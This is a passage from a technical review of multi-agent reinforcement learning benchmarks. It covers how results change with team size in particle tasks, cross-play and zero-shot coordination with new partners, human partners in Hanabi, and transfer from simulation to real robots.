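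The researchers could not obtain all the data they wanted. One link was broken, a set of 62 datasets failed to download, and the owners of another had never made it available. The review is inconsistent about predator-prey. Its summary lists all 12 particle-task datasets as accessible and tested, and its appendix links to the predator-prey recordings. But the researchers also write in the appendix that they could not access those recordings, and the results table marks them as "Not available". The total of 47 adds up only if predator-prey is excluded, so the review offers no new evidence on that task.

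The recordings alone might not have been enough, because testing the predators in their original environment required trained policies for the prey, and Formanek and colleagues found few instructions for loading them. The particle-task code that came with the recordings also differed from PettingZoo's version.

Copied scores can carry errors into later work. Lee, Lee and Zhang tested their method, MAC-Flow, on the same cooperative navigation recordings in 2026. For two older methods, ICQ and OMAR, their table contains the same numbers as the 2024 review, but with the names swapped in all four rows. The mistake is probably in the newer table, since the higher scores in the review belong to OMAR, the method the original paper proposed. Its caption also describes every ± as two standard deviations over six seeds, while the review describes the same figures as one standard deviation over five.

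MAC-Flow has the highest average in that table, at 65.8. The table doesn't include the simple baseline from 2024, which averages 113.9 on the same four sets of recordings.

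## How results change with the number of agents

Most of the scores so far come from teams of two to six. To test whether an algorithm works for larger teams, researchers usually increase the number of agents, N, and train again. If the score drops, learning may have become harder, because each agent's actions account for less of the team's reward. Coordination may also have become harder, because more agents have more ways to clash. Or the task may have changed by accident, because its designers chose the disc and arena sizes for about three agents.

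### A signal that halves with each agent

Lowe and colleagues use a one-step game to isolate the difficulty of learning. Each of N agents chooses action 1 with probability θᵢ and action 0 otherwise. The team earns 1 if every agent chooses action 1, and nothing otherwise, so the expected reward J is the product of all the θᵢ. If every θᵢ starts at 0.5, the true gradient of J with respect to each θᵢ is 0.5 to the power N − 1. This is positive, so every agent should choose action 1 more often.

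A policy gradient algorithm has to estimate that gradient from play. Its estimate for agent i after one game is

R × (aᵢ/θᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − θᵢ)),

where R is the reward and aᵢ is the agent's action. At θᵢ = 0.5, the bracket equals 2 for action 1 and −2 for action 0. But R is zero unless every agent chose action 1, which happens with probability 0.5 to the power N. A single sample therefore points the right way 1 time in 8 with three agents, 1 in 64 with six and 1 in 1,024 with ten. The other samples don't point the wrong way. They are zero, so the agents learn nothing from them. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one useful sample, three agents need 23 games, ten need about 3,100, and twenty need about 3.1 million.

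The proposition as printed describes a game that rewards any agreement, whether all the agents choose 1 or all choose 0, and its result is false for that game. At θᵢ = 0.5, raising one agent's probability of choosing 1 makes agreement on 1 more likely by exactly as much as it makes agreement on 0 less likely, so the true gradient is zero and no sampled gradient can point in its direction. This is the two-convention game with N players, where chance has to move the team towards one convention. The proof in the appendix switches to a game that rewards only agreement on 1, and the result holds there.

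Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite the proposition for the claim that the variance of policy gradients can grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it doesn't support that claim. In this game the variance shrinks, as Lowe and colleagues point out, because nearly every estimate is zero. However, the gradient shrinks faster than the standard deviation of one estimate. With N agents, the ratio of the first to the second is 1/√(2ᴺ − 1), or 0.38 for three agents and 0.03 for ten.

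A centralised critic helps, but it can't learn what success is worth until the team has succeeded by chance. If the critic has learned the rewards perfectly, an agent can learn from any game in which all its teammates chose action 1, even if it chose 0 itself. At least one agent then gets a useful signal in N + 1 of the 2ᴺ possible outcomes, instead of in only one. For ten agents, that is 11 outcomes out of 1,024.

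How much of this carries over to the benchmarks depends on the reward. If the team earned 1 for each agent that chose action 1, each agent's choice would account for 1/N of the variance in the reward, and the number of games needed to detect its effect would grow roughly in proportion to N. Cooperative navigation is closer to this case, because the reward changes at nearly every step and covering some landmarks is better than covering none.

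Larger teams also need larger networks. Lowe and colleagues write that the input to MADDPG's critic grows linearly with the number of agents, N, depending on what information it includes. In cooperative navigation, the input grows quadratically if the critic receives every agent's full observation. Each observation has 6N numbers, so the critic receives 6N², or 54 for three agents, 600 for ten and 15,000 for fifty. Most of these are redundant, since 6N numbers are enough to describe every position and velocity. Jensen and Goppelsroeder avoid this growth by limiting critics to an agent's two nearest teammates.

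A central policy that chooses every agent's action must select from a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, three agents have 125 joint actions and ten have almost 9.8 million. Gupta and colleagues reduced the number of outputs by having the network produce a separate set of action probabilities for each agent, which takes 15 outputs for three agents and 50 for ten. The network still had to process every agent's observations.

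### More landmarks to divide

If each of N agents in cooperative navigation independently picks one of N landmarks at random, the chance that all the picks differ is N!/Nᴺ, which falls very quickly as N grows. The average share of landmarks that at least one agent picks is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which hardly changes as N grows.

| Agents | Chance that all picks differ | Share of landmarks picked |
|---|---|---|
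| 3 | 22% | 70% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 65% |

How much harder cooperative navigation gets with more agents depends on the measure of success. Covering every landmark is far harder with ten agents than with three, but agents that each pick a landmark at random cover almost as large a share of the landmarks with ten as with three.

Real agents do better than this because they see each other and have 25 steps to adjust. An agent can turn away when a teammate is closer to the same landmark. Repeatedly matching the closest unmatched agent and landmark works for a team of any size. Ten agents can divide ten landmarks in about 3.6 million ways, but they need to compare only 100 distances to apply this rule. Mistakes can spread further in a larger team, though. If one agent takes a teammate's landmark, the teammate has to take someone else's, and so on.

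Fixed roles also work with any number of agents, but they become more wasteful as the team grows. An agent that always goes to landmark 1 travels an average distance of 1.04 regardless of team size, and in a large team it will usually pass closer landmarks on the way.

Adding agents can make coordination easier. In predator-prey, it takes four predators, not three, to block every escape route from a distance when the prey is 30 per cent faster. Ryu, Shin and Park (2020), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network*, trained three predators against three prey and then tested the same policies with other numbers of each. When the predators outnumbered the prey, they caught all the prey in nearly every episode.

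### The square stays the same size

In cooperative navigation, the starting square is 2 by 2 and each agent has a radius of 0.15, regardless of the number of agents, N. The table shows how a random layout changes as N increases.

| Agents | Area of the discs as a share of the square | Pairs of landmarks too close to occupy without contact | Teammates that each agent overlaps | Landmarks with an agent within 0.1 |
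|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2.8 | 0.6 | 7% |
| 50 | 88% | 76 | 3.0 | 31% |

With ten agents, a typical layout has about three pairs of landmarks that are too close for two agents to cover without colliding, so even a perfect team can seldom reach a reward of zero, whereas a perfect team of three usually can. With fifty agents, the agents' discs would fill 88 per cent of the square. The tightest packing of equal discs fills only about 91 per cent of a surface, so agents would have almost no room to move without pushing each other. The square has no walls, so some agents could move outside it, but all the landmarks are inside.

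Adding agents and landmarks makes the task harder because the square gets more crowded, but it also shortens the distance agents must travel to reach a landmark. If we ignore the edges of the square, the average distance from a landmark to the nearest randomly placed agent is about 1/√N, which is 0.32 with ten agents and 0.14 with fifty, before anyone has moved. If a landmark counts as covered when an agent is within 0.1, fifty randomly placed agents cover nearly a third of the landmarks by chance. The average distance can therefore improve in a larger team even if its members are no better at dividing the landmarks among themselves.

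Researchers can keep the crowding constant by shrinking the discs or enlarging the square. Shrinking the discs, to a radius of 0.082 for ten agents and 0.037 for fifty, still leaves the landmarks closer together. Enlarging the square, to 3.7 on a side for ten agents and 8.2 for fifty, also keeps the distances between neighbouring landmarks about the same, so it isolates the effect of team size better. In the larger square, agents with fixed roles might fail to reach a distant landmark in 25 steps, while agents that divide the landmarks by distance would have much shorter journeys.

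### MPE2's options for larger teams

The Farama Foundation's documentation for MPE2's version of cooperative navigation lists several settings that seem to address these problems. N sets the number of agents and landmarks together. The option dynamic_rescaling adjusts the size of agents and landmarks "based on the screen size", so it seems to affect how the program draws the discs. The description doesn't mention the number of agents, so researchers can't assume this option prevents crowding.

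Two other options limit what an agent observes: num_agent_neighbors restricts it to the nearest teammates, and num_landmark_neighbors to the nearest landmarks. The program lists the nearest first and fills unused places with zeros, so the observation always has the same length. With two teammates and three landmarks, that length is 18 numbers, the same as in the default three-agent game. A network trained with three agents could then control agents in a team of fifty, which it couldn't do with full observations because those would have 300 numbers.

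Limiting the view also changes the coordination problem. Each agent's observation lists the nearest landmark first, so the order differs between agents and the team can no longer use a common order to assign fixed roles. An agent may also find that teammates have taken all three landmarks it can see, and not know where a free one is. Either change could cause a drop in the score between full and limited views.

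MPE2's training stages turn on the collision penalty but do not add agents. Researchers who want the team to grow during training have to create a new environment with a larger N each time they add agents.

### Do rankings hold as teams grow?

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained eleven algorithms on cooperative navigation with four, five and eight agents. They used five seeds and 10 million time steps for every team size. The table shows the average returns of six of the algorithms, with each one's rank among all eleven in brackets. CDS and EMC both add exploration methods to QPLEX.

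| Algorithm | 4 agents | 5 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPLEX | −767 (1) | −1,801 (2) | −13,260 (11) |
| CDS | −809 (2) | −1,642 (1) | −6,251 (6) |
| MAPPO | −971 (4) | −1,910 (3) | −5,926 (1) |
| A2C with a centralised critic | −1,190 (8) | −2,313 (9) | −5,962 (2) |
| EMC | −1,216 (9) | −1,962 (6) | −6,219 (3) |
| QMIX | −1,278 (10) | −2,531 (10) | −6,414 (7) |

Of the eleven algorithms, QPLEX was best with four agents and worst with eight. The rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, is 0.88 between the four-agent and five-agent results. Between four and eight agents it is −0.05, so the four-agent ranking did not usefully predict the eight-agent one. Excluding QPLEX raises this second correlation only to 0.26.

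Some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance. With eight agents, the six best algorithms are within 6 per cent of each other, so small differences between seeds could reorder them. QPLEX's fall is much larger, but its average has a ± value of 6,200, which suggests that only some of its runs failed badly.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that methods like QMIX and QPLEX, which combine the agents' values into a team value, tend to settle on poor policies as the number of agents grows. But CDS and EMC, which are both built on QPLEX, scored about −6,250 and −6,220 with eight agents, with little variation, so combining values can't be the whole reason QPLEX failed. The researchers also used default or previously published settings with little further tuning, so some algorithms' scores may have dropped because their settings suited smaller teams.

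The comparison doesn't include teams of three agents. In Papoudakis and colleagues' earlier experiment with three agents, QMIX was the best of nine algorithms. Four of those algorithms also appear in the newer comparison, and QMIX ranks last of the four at every team size. The earlier experiment also used tuned settings and longer training, so team size is only one of several differences that could explain QMIX's lower rank.

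The returns can't be compared directly between team sizes, because they appear to scale with the cube of the number of agents, N. The best return fell from −767 with four agents to −5,926 with eight, but dividing the best return at each size by N³ gives −12.0, −13.1 and −11.6. A cubic scale would arise if the program added up the distances to N landmarks, summed that total over N agents, gave the sum to every agent, and then summed again over the agents. If so, and if episodes lasted the software's default 25 steps, the average landmark was about half a unit from its nearest agent at each step, and this distance hardly changed with team size. This would also explain why the scores are so much lower than in the three-agent experiment.

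Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, tested their method, SMPE, with three, four, five and eight agents, using six seeds and 10 million steps. SMPE builds on A2C with a centralised critic. Each agent learns to predict useful parts of its teammates' observations from its own, and its policy uses a compressed version of that prediction. SMPE outperformed four other algorithms, including MAPPO and plain A2C with a centralised critic, as the team grew.

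SMPE kept its lead from three agents to eight in a test by its own designers. Their explanation, that SMPE helps agents in larger teams stay aware of available landmarks, is less convincing because agents in this task already observe every landmark. SMPE may instead help agents estimate their teammates' velocities, as memory can, or learn a more useful summary of a long observation.

### Starting with a small team

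Gupta and colleagues found that returns in multi-walker dropped as they trained larger teams. They attribute this partly to harder learning, though each extra walker is also another one that can fall. A walker senses only its neighbours and the package, so a policy trained in a small team can control walkers in a larger one unchanged. Policies often failed when used in larger teams this way, possibly because eight walkers in a team of ten have a neighbour on both sides, which never happens in a team of two.

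The researchers therefore trained one policy on teams of two to ten, using a curriculum, a series of tasks that become harder. At each stage, the program picked one team size most often but sometimes picked others. If the curriculum included every size, the program initially picked two walkers about 53 per cent of the time and each other size about 6 per cent. When the policy's return at the most common size passed a threshold, the program began picking the next size most often. Training ended when the policy passed the threshold at every size.

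The resulting policy beat policies trained for a single team size. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small teams provided easier practice and that the variety of sizes kept the policy from settling on a poor solution. This policy also trained on more episodes, but they point out that the other policies had converged at lower returns, which makes extra training alone a less likely explanation. Training a policy on a random mixture of sizes for the same number of episodes would show whether the order mattered.

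Long and colleagues extended the idea in 2020 with Evolutionary Population Curriculum (EPC). Their Food Collection task resembles cooperative navigation. N agents try to occupy N food locations, and the team earns 6/N per step for each occupied location. Occupying every location therefore earns 6 per step for any N, whereas the scale of the usual reward changes with N. However, the researchers also added collision penalties and rewards that made training easier.

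EPC started with three agents and doubled the team to 6, 12 and 24. It works as follows:

- Train three separate teams with MADDPG. Their networks use attention, which gives each observed object a weight and adds up the results, so the same network can handle any number of objects.
- Form six larger teams by joining every possible pair of the three, including each team with a copy of itself.
- Train all six at the new size, keep the three with the highest average reward, and repeat.

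EPC clearly had the best score at every team size in Food Collection, while ordinary MADDPG fell sharply behind as teams grew. In an example episode, the EPC agents spread out over the food, while only one MADDPG agent occupied any. Long and colleagues also tested the final policies on teams twice as large as any in training. EPC kept a large advantage over MADDPG with attention and over a simpler curriculum without selection.

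These results don't show how much performance fell in absolute terms, because Long and colleagues rescaled the rewards to between 0 and 1 separately at each team size. A method's score can therefore fall because its competitors improved. EPC also chose the best teams at every stage, so some of its lead may come from picking lucky training runs. The simpler curriculum is the most useful comparison, because it grows the team without selecting among several teams. With six sheep and four wolves in Grassland, a predator-prey game, it did about as well as training from scratch, but it did much better with larger populations. So growing the team gradually seems to help even without selection, though it may make little difference in the small teams that most papers test.

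### Dozens and hundreds of agents

The number of agents in a task can be much larger than the number that have to coordinate. Gupta and colleagues put 200 pursuers and 200 evaders on a 128 by 128 grid, where catching an evader took at least 16 pursuers in the same cell. Each pursuer saw the 21 by 21 cells around it. That area would contain about five pursuers if they were spread out at random, so they had to gather before they could catch anything. A standard network learned unsatisfactory behaviour, but a convolutional network, which is designed for images, learned to make captures. The task is a demanding test of coordination among 16 agents, but it doesn't require all 200 to follow one plan.

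The 2026 version of predator-prey with 20 predators and 10 prey needs even less coordination for its size, because one predator can capture prey alone.

Ryu and colleagues trained a shared policy for cooperative navigation with three agents, then used it without further training to control 50 and 100. Each agent observed only its three nearest teammates and three landmarks. They also made the agents "25 times smaller" so that they would fit. If this refers to area, 100 agents fill about 7 per cent of the standard square, close to the 5 per cent filled by three normal agents. If it refers to radius, 100 agents fill only 0.3 per cent, and collisions almost disappear.

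| Agents | Average penalty, Ryu and colleagues' method | Landmarks occupied | Average penalty, ATOC | Landmarks occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (training size) | 0.15 | not given | 0.17 | not given |
| 50 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.09 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.07 | 81% |

The penalties of Ryu and colleagues' method and ATOC, an earlier method whose agents exchange messages, both fell as the team grew, although the agents had not trained at the larger sizes. This was probably because the landmarks were closer together. The penalty depended on each agent's distance to its nearest landmark, and for a randomly placed agent that distance falls by about three quarters when the number of landmarks rises from 3 to 50. The penalty of Ryu and colleagues' method fell by only two thirds.

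The share of landmarks occupied is better evidence of coordination. If every agent went to its nearest landmark, a team of 50 would occupy at most 64 per cent of the landmarks on average, and a team of 100 at most 63 per cent. Under the trained policy, the teams occupied 90 and 96 per cent respectively, so the agents were probably spreading out in response to one another. The reward barely encouraged this. In this version, two agents at the same landmark lose no reward for leaving another one empty, and only the collision penalty gives them a reason to separate.

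The experiment suggests that agents can learn a local rule for sharing landmarks in a team of three and use it in a team of a hundred. It doesn't show that algorithms keep the same ranking in larger teams, because Ryu and colleagues could compare only two methods at those sizes. MADDPG and their other baseline used networks that could not accept a different number of agents.

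## Transfer to new partners and to real teams

Nearly all the scores so far come from agents tested with the teammates they trained with, in the simulator they trained in. A policy transfers if it still works when part of that setting changes. Success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with another, so each needs its own test.

| What changes | What a test has to show |
|---|---|
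| The partners | Agents from separate training runs score about as well together as with their own teams |
| The conditions, such as layout, speed, noise or a missing teammate | The team still beats a good rule that ignores teammates under the same conditions |
| The bodies | The same policies work on physical robots, with no more accidents than in simulation |
| The kind of partner, such as a person or another developer's AI system | The agent does well with partners whose habits its designers could not choose |

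### When both agents go left

In the earlier example with one landmark on the left and one on the right, two agents start above and below the centre, equally far from both landmarks, so they need a convention. In one training run, the upper agent learns to go left and the lower one right. In another run, they learn the opposite. Both teams cover both landmarks and earn the same return.

If we pair the upper agent from the first run with the lower agent from the second, both go left. The right landmark stays empty, one unit away, and under the default reward each agent receives about −1 per step instead of 0. The other mixed pair fails in the same way, with both agents going right. Seeing each other doesn't necessarily help, because the two agents in the first pair stay equally close to the left landmark all the way there, and each learned its final policy with a partner that went to the other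 side.

Exact ties are rare in random layouts, so agents that divide the landmarks by distance can often agree without a shared convention. This may explain why Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect from mixing cooperative navigation teams trained with different seeds. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, they wanted tasks in which such teams clash, so they ruled this one out. If three agents had learned arbitrary fixed roles in each run, two thirds of mixed teams would have left a landmark empty. The result suggests that the agents mostly relied on positions, although a test with few runs can miss a moderate loss.

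### Policy ensembles

The policy ensembles of Lowe and colleagues, described earlier for prey, were an early attempt to train agents that could cope with different policies. Using ensembles for predators as well raised the predators' touches per episode from 0.125 to 0.17 against ensemble-trained prey, but by only 5 per cent against single-policy prey.

Lowe and colleagues name cooperative navigation as one of the tasks, but their results table covers keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey. These are tests against new rivals, which the ensembles were mainly meant to handle.

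The training method also did little to prepare agents for new teammates. To speed up learning, Lowe and colleagues made all the cooperating agents use the same policy from the ensemble in each episode. In the two-landmark example, the first policy could send the upper agent left and the second could send it right, but agents following different conventions would never be paired in training. If each agent drew its policy independently, half the episodes would pair conflicting conventions, and training would reward more flexible behavior.

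### Cross-play and Other-Play

Researchers distinguish two versions of the problem of working with new partners. In zero-shot coordination, designers agree on a learning algorithm but train their agents separately, and the agents then have to work together without having practiced together. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins a team that may have learned in some other way, and it can usually adapt to its teammates as they act.

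Researchers usually test zero-shot coordination with cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. They compare the average score of these pairs with the self-play score, which agents earn with the partners they trained with. If ten runs of the two-landmark example split evenly between the conventions, 25 of the 45 pairs of runs clash. Once the agents have arrived, the average reward per step is 0 in self-play and about −0.56 in cross-play. With only three runs, the chance that all of them learn the same convention is one in four, and in that case the two scores don't differ.

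*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but separately trained agents have no way to agree on which of the nine to choose. Choosing among them at random earns an average of 0.11, so strangers do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

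Other-Play trains agents to find such solutions. It uses the symmetries of a task, which are ways of relabelling it that leave its rules unchanged. If φ is a symmetry and J is the expected return, the method maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies. For the two landmarks, one symmetry swaps left and right. The partner of an agent that goes left would then go right in half the training episodes and left in the other half, so "upper agent left" would no longer pay. The agents would do better to make a first move, watch the partner and change course if they clash.

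Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, where swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged. They trained 12 models per method, using three seeds for each of four network designs. SAD is an existing Hanabi algorithm, and the auxiliary task trains it to predict which cards are playable.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
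| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points out of a possible 25, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07, so the self-play scores here do not predict the cross-play scores.

Other-Play needs a researcher to supply the task's symmetries, and not every convention comes from a symmetry. Walkers trained in different runs might learn different speeds or hold their heads at different heights. Relabelling the task doesn't turn a fast gait into a slow one, so Other-Play would probably do little to make such walkers compatible.

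#### Partners from other programs

Cross-play between seeds is an easy test in one respect, because all the agents come from the same code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this matters for Other-Play. They created 22 implementations by changing details such as the network type and learning rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each to play Yokai, another cooperative game. They discarded 11 implementations whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another.

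This supports the test that needs fewer resources, but given the uncertainty, there could still be a gap of about 0.3 points. One team also wrote all the variants, and variants from separate companies might differ in ways that team did not try. The agents had also trained with Other-Play, so the result may not hold for the ordinary algorithms in most particle-task papers. Wolski and colleagues cite earlier work in which settings of ordinary IPPO, including how strongly it rewards random behaviour, meaningfully affected cross-play.

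Other researchers use a wider range of partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that agents with the same architecture may share implicit knowledge about each other, so it also pairs its agents with 40 partners from four algorithms that were not designed for coordinating with unfamiliar partners.

Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests, made unfamiliar partners part of a standard evaluation. Wang and colleagues describe it as mostly measuring how well agents raise the group's total welfare when they play with unknown agents. But it focuses on games in which the agents' interests partly conflict, so a low score can come from selfishness. Selfishness can't explain a low score when agents share a reward, so Melting Pot does not replace cross-play on cooperative navigation or multi-walker.

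### Strangers in predator-prey

Wang and colleagues built a version of predator-prey to test mixed teams directly. Three predators chase a prey that follows a fixed, pretrained policy for up to 100 steps. The team earns 1 for each step in which at least two predators touch the prey, plus a small reward based on distance. The researchers trained five teams with each of five algorithms, then combined one or two predators from one team with the rest from another. The table shows average returns, with the last column averaged over partners from the four other algorithms.

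| Algorithm | With its own team | With teams from other algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 23.3 | 4.4 |
| IPPO | 17.0 | 3.8 |
| VDN | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| MAPPO | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Independent Q-learning | 2.0 | 2.4 |

QMIX lost 81 per cent of its return and IPPO 77 per cent. The gap between them shrank from 6.3 points to about half a point, well within the uncertainty. Testing only complete teams would put QMIX clearly first, but that lead would matter little to someone who wanted to add a predator to an existing team.

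A mixed team can also score badly because one partner is weak. Independent Q-learners scored only 2.0 with their own team, so they could hardly help anyone else. But a weak partner doesn't explain the results for the four stronger algorithms, because every mixed pair of them scored less than either algorithm's own team. QMIX and VDN predators together earned 8.7, for example, although their own teams earned 23.3 and 14.3. This is good evidence that the teams had learned incompatible ways to hunt.

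Agents worked better with partners trained by similar algorithms. QMIX and VDN are similar, as are IPPO and MAPPO. Teams that mixed algorithms within these pairs earned 8.7 and 8.8, but teams that mixed them across pairs earned only 1.9 to 2.7. Cross-play among agents trained by one algorithm could therefore make them look more adaptable than they are.

#### Training for unfamiliar teammates

Wang and colleagues' own method, POAM, trains agents in mixed teams. A network with memory learns to predict what the teammates observe and do, and the policy uses the network's summary of them to adapt. They trained POAM with one team from each of the five algorithms, then tested it with teams from new seeds. Its return fell with these unfamiliar teammates, but it still did significantly better in predator-prey than a version of IPPO trained in the same mixed teams. By the end of training, POAM's predictions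 became more accurate over the course of each episode, which suggests that it was learning about its current teammates.

An agent that can join a team of strangers may still work badly with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues show this with a game in which exactly one of three agents must choose 1. If two strangers each choose 1 a third of the time, the team wins 4/9 of rounds whatever a single newcomer does. Two newcomers joining one stranger can raise this to 2/3 if one always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, because the team then wins whenever the stranger chooses 0. In the experiment, agents trained to join alone earned 22.5 of a possible 50 points as a pair, while agents trained to join in groups earned 48.9.

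Other versions of these tasks require agents to work out what a teammate intends. In *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022), two predators must catch two sleeping prey, so they have to decide who takes which one. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) uses a grid version of cooperative navigation in which the team earns 1 for covering two destinations at once. The learning agent loses 0.2 if it arrives while the other destination is empty. It sees only the 5 by 5 area around itself, so it often has to guess whether a teammate is about to arrive. A single attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a teammate covering the other destination is above 1/6, so a fairly crude guess about teammates can be enough.

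*RecBayes* (2025) puts an agent into predator teams with different hand-written strategies. In one strategy, predators make no assumptions about their teammates. In another, they plan positions around the prey to trap it and assume that everyone follows the same plan. If the added agent misidentifies the second kind of team, it can leave a gap around the prey even if it chases well.

### Partners who are people

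The best evidence here on human partners comes from Hanabi. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the first and 85 per cent with the second. Two different people played each deal, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 deals and tied on two. If the two agents were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur about one time in 250.

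The ordinary agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. A high cross-play score therefore did not guarantee success with people. A comparable test in the particle tasks would let a person steer one disc or predator and compare the team's score with the score when the person plays with a simple scripted partner. Reaction time would matter in this test, unlike in a card game.

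### Changed conditions

The particle tasks already vary the layout by starting each episode from random positions, which is an advantage over benchmarks with fixed starting positions. Tessera and colleagues cite a study which found that on many SMAC maps, a team can succeed with actions that ignore what its agents observe. Fixed positions can also make learning easier. In the speaker-and-listener game, Lowe and colleagues found that standard policy gradient methods could learn when the starting positions were fixed and evenly spread, but failed when the positions were random.

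Changes in the physics can lower a team's score without any failure of coordination. If a disc in cooperative navigation lost 15 per cent of its speed per step instead of 25 per cent, it would drift 1.13 units instead of 0.6 after it reached top speed and stopped pushing. A team could agree on who goes where and still overshoot every landmark. Researchers would have to record which landmark each agent headed for to distinguish overshooting from a broken convention. The earlier test with noisy observations has the same weakness.

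When a teammate is removed, predator-prey tests adaptation better than cooperative navigation does, as long as the prey flees and treats the edge as a barrier. In the earlier example with three landmarks, two agents can reduce the total distance to 0.94 at best, by covering any two of the landmarks. Agents with fixed roles therefore get the best possible reward without adapting to the loss. In predator-prey, two predators have to change their plan, because they can no longer cover as many escape routes and need to drive the prey towards an edge.

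### From discs to robots

The particle world leaves out much of what makes a robot team difficult to control:

- **Body dynamics:** A disc can push in any direction at any time. A wheeled robot may have to turn first.
- **Delay:** An action takes effect in the same step, while a real motor responds late.
- **Sensor error:** Agents normally receive exact positions.
- **Communication:** In the tasks with messages, these normally arrive intact and on time.
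- **Safety limits:** Discs bounce off each other and lose a little reward. A collision between robots can damage them or end the experiment.

Multi-walker includes jointed bodies and slightly noisy readings of neighbours, and Sintes and colleagues added delays to it, but its walkers are still simulated.

In *MARBLER*, Torbati, Lohiya and colleagues (2023) compare MPE with VMAS, Bettini and colleagues' 2022 simulator, which extends the particle approach and trains much faster on graphics processors. They report that neither has robot-based dynamics or a way to run policies on real robots. MARBLER connects common multi-agent algorithms to the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory where researchers anywhere can run programs on up to 20 small robots. Earlier tests of learned policies on real teams had mostly used two to four robots on custom equipment, which made them hard to repeat.

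Torbati and colleagues trained four algorithms on four tasks with four to six robots, in a simulator that closely resembles the laboratory. For each algorithm and task, they took the best of five training runs and tested it in 100 simulated episodes and ten real ones. In one task, where robots that can sense prey have to guide others that cannot, average rewards were only 3 to 8 per cent lower on the real robots than in simulation, and the algorithms ranked in the same order. With ten real episodes per algorithm, differences of this size could be due to chance.

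Simulation and reality differed more clearly in accidents. The simulated robots never collided in the main experiment, but the real ones did in three of 160 episodes. Real robots also left the arena in seven of 160 episodes, compared with 11 of 1,600 in simulation. Most of these cases involved QMIX without parameter sharing. In a transport task, that method's robots went out of bounds in 1 per cent of simulated episodes and 30 per cent of real ones, and its average reward fell from −11.3 to −18.5.

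The main tests used a strict safety program that slowed robots almost to a stop when they came within 20 centimetres of each other. The researchers also trained VDN with safety settings like the laboratory's defaults, which act at 17 centimetres and slow the robots less. The robots had no collisions in 100 simulated episodes but collided in three of ten real ones. If collisions were equally likely in simulation and reality, all three would fall among the ten real episodes only about once in 1,800 times. The simulation therefore understated the collision rate, although ten episodes are too few to measure the real rate precisely.

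Even these robot tests leave out some difficulties. The Robotarium tracks its robots with eight motion-capture cameras, and Torbati and colleagues gave their teams full communication. A warehouse robot that has to locate its teammates with its own sensors and communicate over an unreliable network faces a harder problem. *KlaskTron*, by Ramachandran Venkatapathy, Schulz and colleagues, describes the high cost of physical platforms and the shortage of standard tests as major obstacles, although its own platform is for rivals rather than teams. Training can also be slow. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) notes that MARBLER does not support parallel simulation or graphics processors, and presents a platform meant to train and deploy robot policies in ten minutes.

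### The case for small tasks

A benchmark can be useful without resembling a warehouse or a road. The lever game has no bodies, obstacles or hidden information, but it isolates the reason two competent agents can fail together. Before Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tried several other methods in Hanabi, including training a population of agents and training agents to reason about simpler versions of their partners. None produced high cross-play scores. The researchers later pointed out that all of these methods would necessarily fail in the lever game too, so testing them on its ten levers could have exposed the problem before anyone trained a Hanabi agent.

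Small tasks also take less computing time. On the same computer, training in MPE is about 3.9 times as fast as training in MARBLER with its safety program. Torbati and colleagues' 80 training runs took 16,084 processor hours, or about 200 hours each. In the same processor time, a researcher could run many more seeds in a particle task, and so would be less likely to mistake a lucky run for a better algorithm.

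Tessera and colleagues used three particle tasks to study how the information available to agents affects what they learn. With the same algorithm, directed influence between agents was above 0.15 in the speaker-and-listener game, where the listener can learn its goal only from short messages, but low in Simple Reference, where agents have a richer channel. Small tasks are reasonable here because the conclusion is about information rather than robots. But the three tasks also differ in their goals and numbers of agents, so changing only the messages within one task would be a cleaner experiment.

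The defence holds when the task contains the mechanism being studied and the comparison changes little else. Peng and colleagues' predator-prey experiment comes close, since it changed whether a solo touch earned a reward or a penalty but kept the physics and the fleeing rule. Randomly moving prey would be a poor choice for studying joint pursuit, even if it took little compute to simulate.

The defence also applies only to claims about the mechanism. An algorithm that avoids relative overgeneralisation in a particle task has solved a real learning problem, and researchers can reasonably try it elsewhere, but its score does not estimate how a robot team will perform. Even MARBLER's simulator, which closely resembles the laboratory, did not predict that the real robots would collide.
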